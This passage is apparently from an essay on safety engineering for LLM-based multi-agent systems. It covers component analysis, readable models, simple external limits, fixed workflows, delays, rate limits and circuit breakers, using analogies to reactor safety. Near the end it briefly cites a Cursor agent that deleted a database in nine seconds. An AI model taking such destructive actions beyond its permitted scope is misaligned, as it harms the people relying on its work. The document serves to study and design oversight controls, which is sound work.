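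The method's predictions of a system's sensitivity correlated at 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that left out the individual agents. The method also identified which agent most needed help. Giving that agent relevant documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 percent more tokens.

This is the best evidence here that people can analyze a group of agents from its parts. It covers six fixed workflows, question-answering tasks and errors that the researchers planted, so it offers little evidence about kinds of error nobody thought to plant. The measurements also go out of date. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) advises retesting any agent after a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole system behaves.

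### One part on the diagram

Replacing a company's five AI agents with one would remove the messages and shared notes between them, but the remaining agent would be the hardest part of the system to analyze. An analyst can cover most of the important failures of a valve by listing "stuck open" and "stuck shut". Nobody has such a list for a large neural network. Its parts do not break, and it produces harmful answers by the same arithmetic as good ones. Testing every input is also impossible. If a model recognizes 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens.

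Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large general-purpose model as a single component packs many components, inputs and human decisions into one without reducing their interactions. A model's scores on safety tests describe the model itself, whereas accidents arise from how it interacts with its users, other software and the organization around it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws a similar lesson from Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

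Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI research neglects "inherently safe" structures. They give no count to support this, and work on filtering training data and limiting agents' access is a partial counterexample. But most of the common techniques they list, such as training models to refuse, testing for known failures and adding filters, leave the hazard in place.

Splitting a job among agents has one advantage for analysts: agents usually send each other ordinary text, which people can read, store and check. Inside a single model, the corresponding steps are long lists of numbers. A group of agents may therefore be easier to investigate after an accident than a single agent, even though the group has more ways to interact.

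### Models that people can read

A more direct remedy is to use a model whose workings people can follow. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) classed this as inherently safe design. They were concerned that a model may learn a pattern that holds in its training data but not in the world. If people can read the model, they can find the pattern and remove it. Varshney and Alemzadeh also recommended leaving out any input that does not cause the outcome, but warned that both measures might reduce accuracy on standard tests.

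Varshney and Alemzadeh did not accept after-the-fact explanations of models that people cannot interpret, because such an explanation is not the rule the model used. Someone who relies on one is like the operators at Three Mile Island, whose panel light showed the signal sent to a valve, not its actual position.

Calling a readable model inherently safer stretches Kletz's term. Deleting a misleading input removes a hazard, but a readable model only helps people find it, and they can still miss it. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less has been spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers were worried about bias, but they had chosen to predict costs. A fully readable model would have shown them a rule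 for doing that, as they intended, and they could still have missed the problem.

Readable models work best on small problems, such as estimating a risk from a dozen measurements. Language models are much harder to make readable. In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small ones with most of the connections between units fixed at zero. They could then trace some simple skills, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, to a few connected units. The parts responsible for a skill were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers struggled to keep larger ones readable. The method is useful for studying models, but it takes too much computing to build the ones that companies deploy.

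### A simple limit outside the model

If nobody can analyze the model, designers can put a part they can analyze between it and the hazard. John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York favor this use of conventional engineering. For example, a neural network might fly a fixed-wing drone while a short, ordinary program blocks any command that would stall the drone. Engineers then have to prove that the program works, which they know how to do, but they don't have to explain the network.

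The limit still has to reflect the physics. A drone that stalls at 15 meters a second in straight, level flight stalls at about 21 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, because the wings must produce twice the lift and lift grows with the square of speed. A program that checked only for 15 would not prevent a stall in the turn. A correct program needs the speed, the bank angle and one formula. It also needs working sensors, so the limit is an active safeguard in Hendershot's terms.

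After a command is blocked, the vehicle still has to do something else. The York researchers use the term "minimum risk state" for a condition that the system can fall back on. A self-driving car may need only tens of seconds to pull over, but a ship may have to sail for several days to reach port, or wait where it is for a rescue. The longer the fallback takes, the more tasks the system has to keep performing without the part that failed.

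This approach suits hazards that depend on something measurable, such as speed, height, temperature or money. It works poorly for bad medical advice or subtly flawed code, which no simple program can recognize. In the repair pipeline, a conventional program could refuse to release a fix that changes the payment system, but it could not tell whether the fix is correct.

### Fewer agents, fixed routes and pauses

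Using fewer agents is often simpler and cheaper. In Kim and colleagues' tests, groups did about as well on average as a single agent, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a coordinated group scored 81 percent higher than a single agent because its members could study regulation, company filings and operations separately. On planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of group did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent.

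Groups of agents seldom helped when a single agent already completed more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Newer models pass that mark on more tasks than the 2025 models in the study, so there is probably less reason to use large groups for this kind of work. A separate checker is the exception for safety, because it is meant to catch errors rather than finish more tasks.

Maas suggests using different kinds of AI in connected systems so that they do not all fail together. In Kim and colleagues' small trial on web research, groups with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average when they mixed models than when they used only the stronger one. Groups that debated as equals did 2 points better with mixed models. The trial measured completed tasks rather than shared mistakes, so it does not show whether mixing models makes systems safer.

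A fixed workflow lets analysts make predictions like Yu and colleagues' because they know which agent will receive each message. But, as with CaMeL, the agents cannot adapt when something unexpected happens. Fixed workflows are therefore best suited to routine jobs where errors have serious consequences, such as paying invoices.

Deliberate delays help if a person or a program uses the time. If each step takes ten seconds and an error's symptom appears five steps later, less than a minute has passed, and a person has had no chance to step in. Waiting an hour before the final action gives the symptom time to appear, and releasing to 1 percent of customers limits the damage in the meantime. But a delay does little about the silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found unless somebody checks the result against its source.

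### Looking for negative feedback

AI systems have no known equivalent of the negative feedback that limits a reactor's power. An agent does not slow down because it makes more errors, and groups of agents can have feedback that makes matters worse. Darius and colleagues describe how trading agents in an electricity market might all react to a small piece of good news by buying. Their purchases would raise the price, the rise would prompt other agents to buy, and news reports about it would bring in still more buyers.

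The reactor engineer's *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, can also describe how a false belief spreads among AI agents. Suppose each agent that has just accepted the belief passes it to 1.5 others on average. At the tenth step, nearly 60 more agents accept it. If each step takes ten seconds, this takes less than two minutes. A ten-minute pause at each step would stretch it to about 100 minutes, which gives people time to respond but leaves *k* at 1.5. A checker that stops half of the false messages lowers *k* to 0.75, and the belief then dies out after reaching about four agents in all.

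Besides letting access expire, companies can set limits that work whatever the cause of a fault. A budget caps how much computing or money an agent can use, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in an hour. A "circuit breaker" program halts the agents when errors or spending rise too fast. The circuit breaker comes closest to the reactor's behavior because it reacts more strongly as things get worse.

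Like permission checks, these are all engineered limits that need software to count, compare and refuse. They also cap activity, not harm. A limit of 1,000 actions an hour would not have stopped the Cursor agent from deleting the database in nine seconds.

Some properties of AI systems limit them without anyone enforcing a rule, but these limits restrict useful work as much as harm. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, so in groups of more than three or four, each agent had little of the fixed computing budget left for its own reasoning. This makes large groups inefficient without making them careful, and a larger budget removes the limit.

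A model that stops when its confidence is low would be closer to real negative feedback. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe classifiers that decline to answer in such cases and pass them to a person. They warn that the confidence score means little for inputs unlike anything in the training data, because the model has no data there to base it on. In a metal-fueled reactor like EBR-II, the feedback comes from the fuel and the surrounding structure, and operators can measure it before relying on it. A model's tendency to stop comes from its training and is least dependable in unfamiliar situations, where people would need it most.
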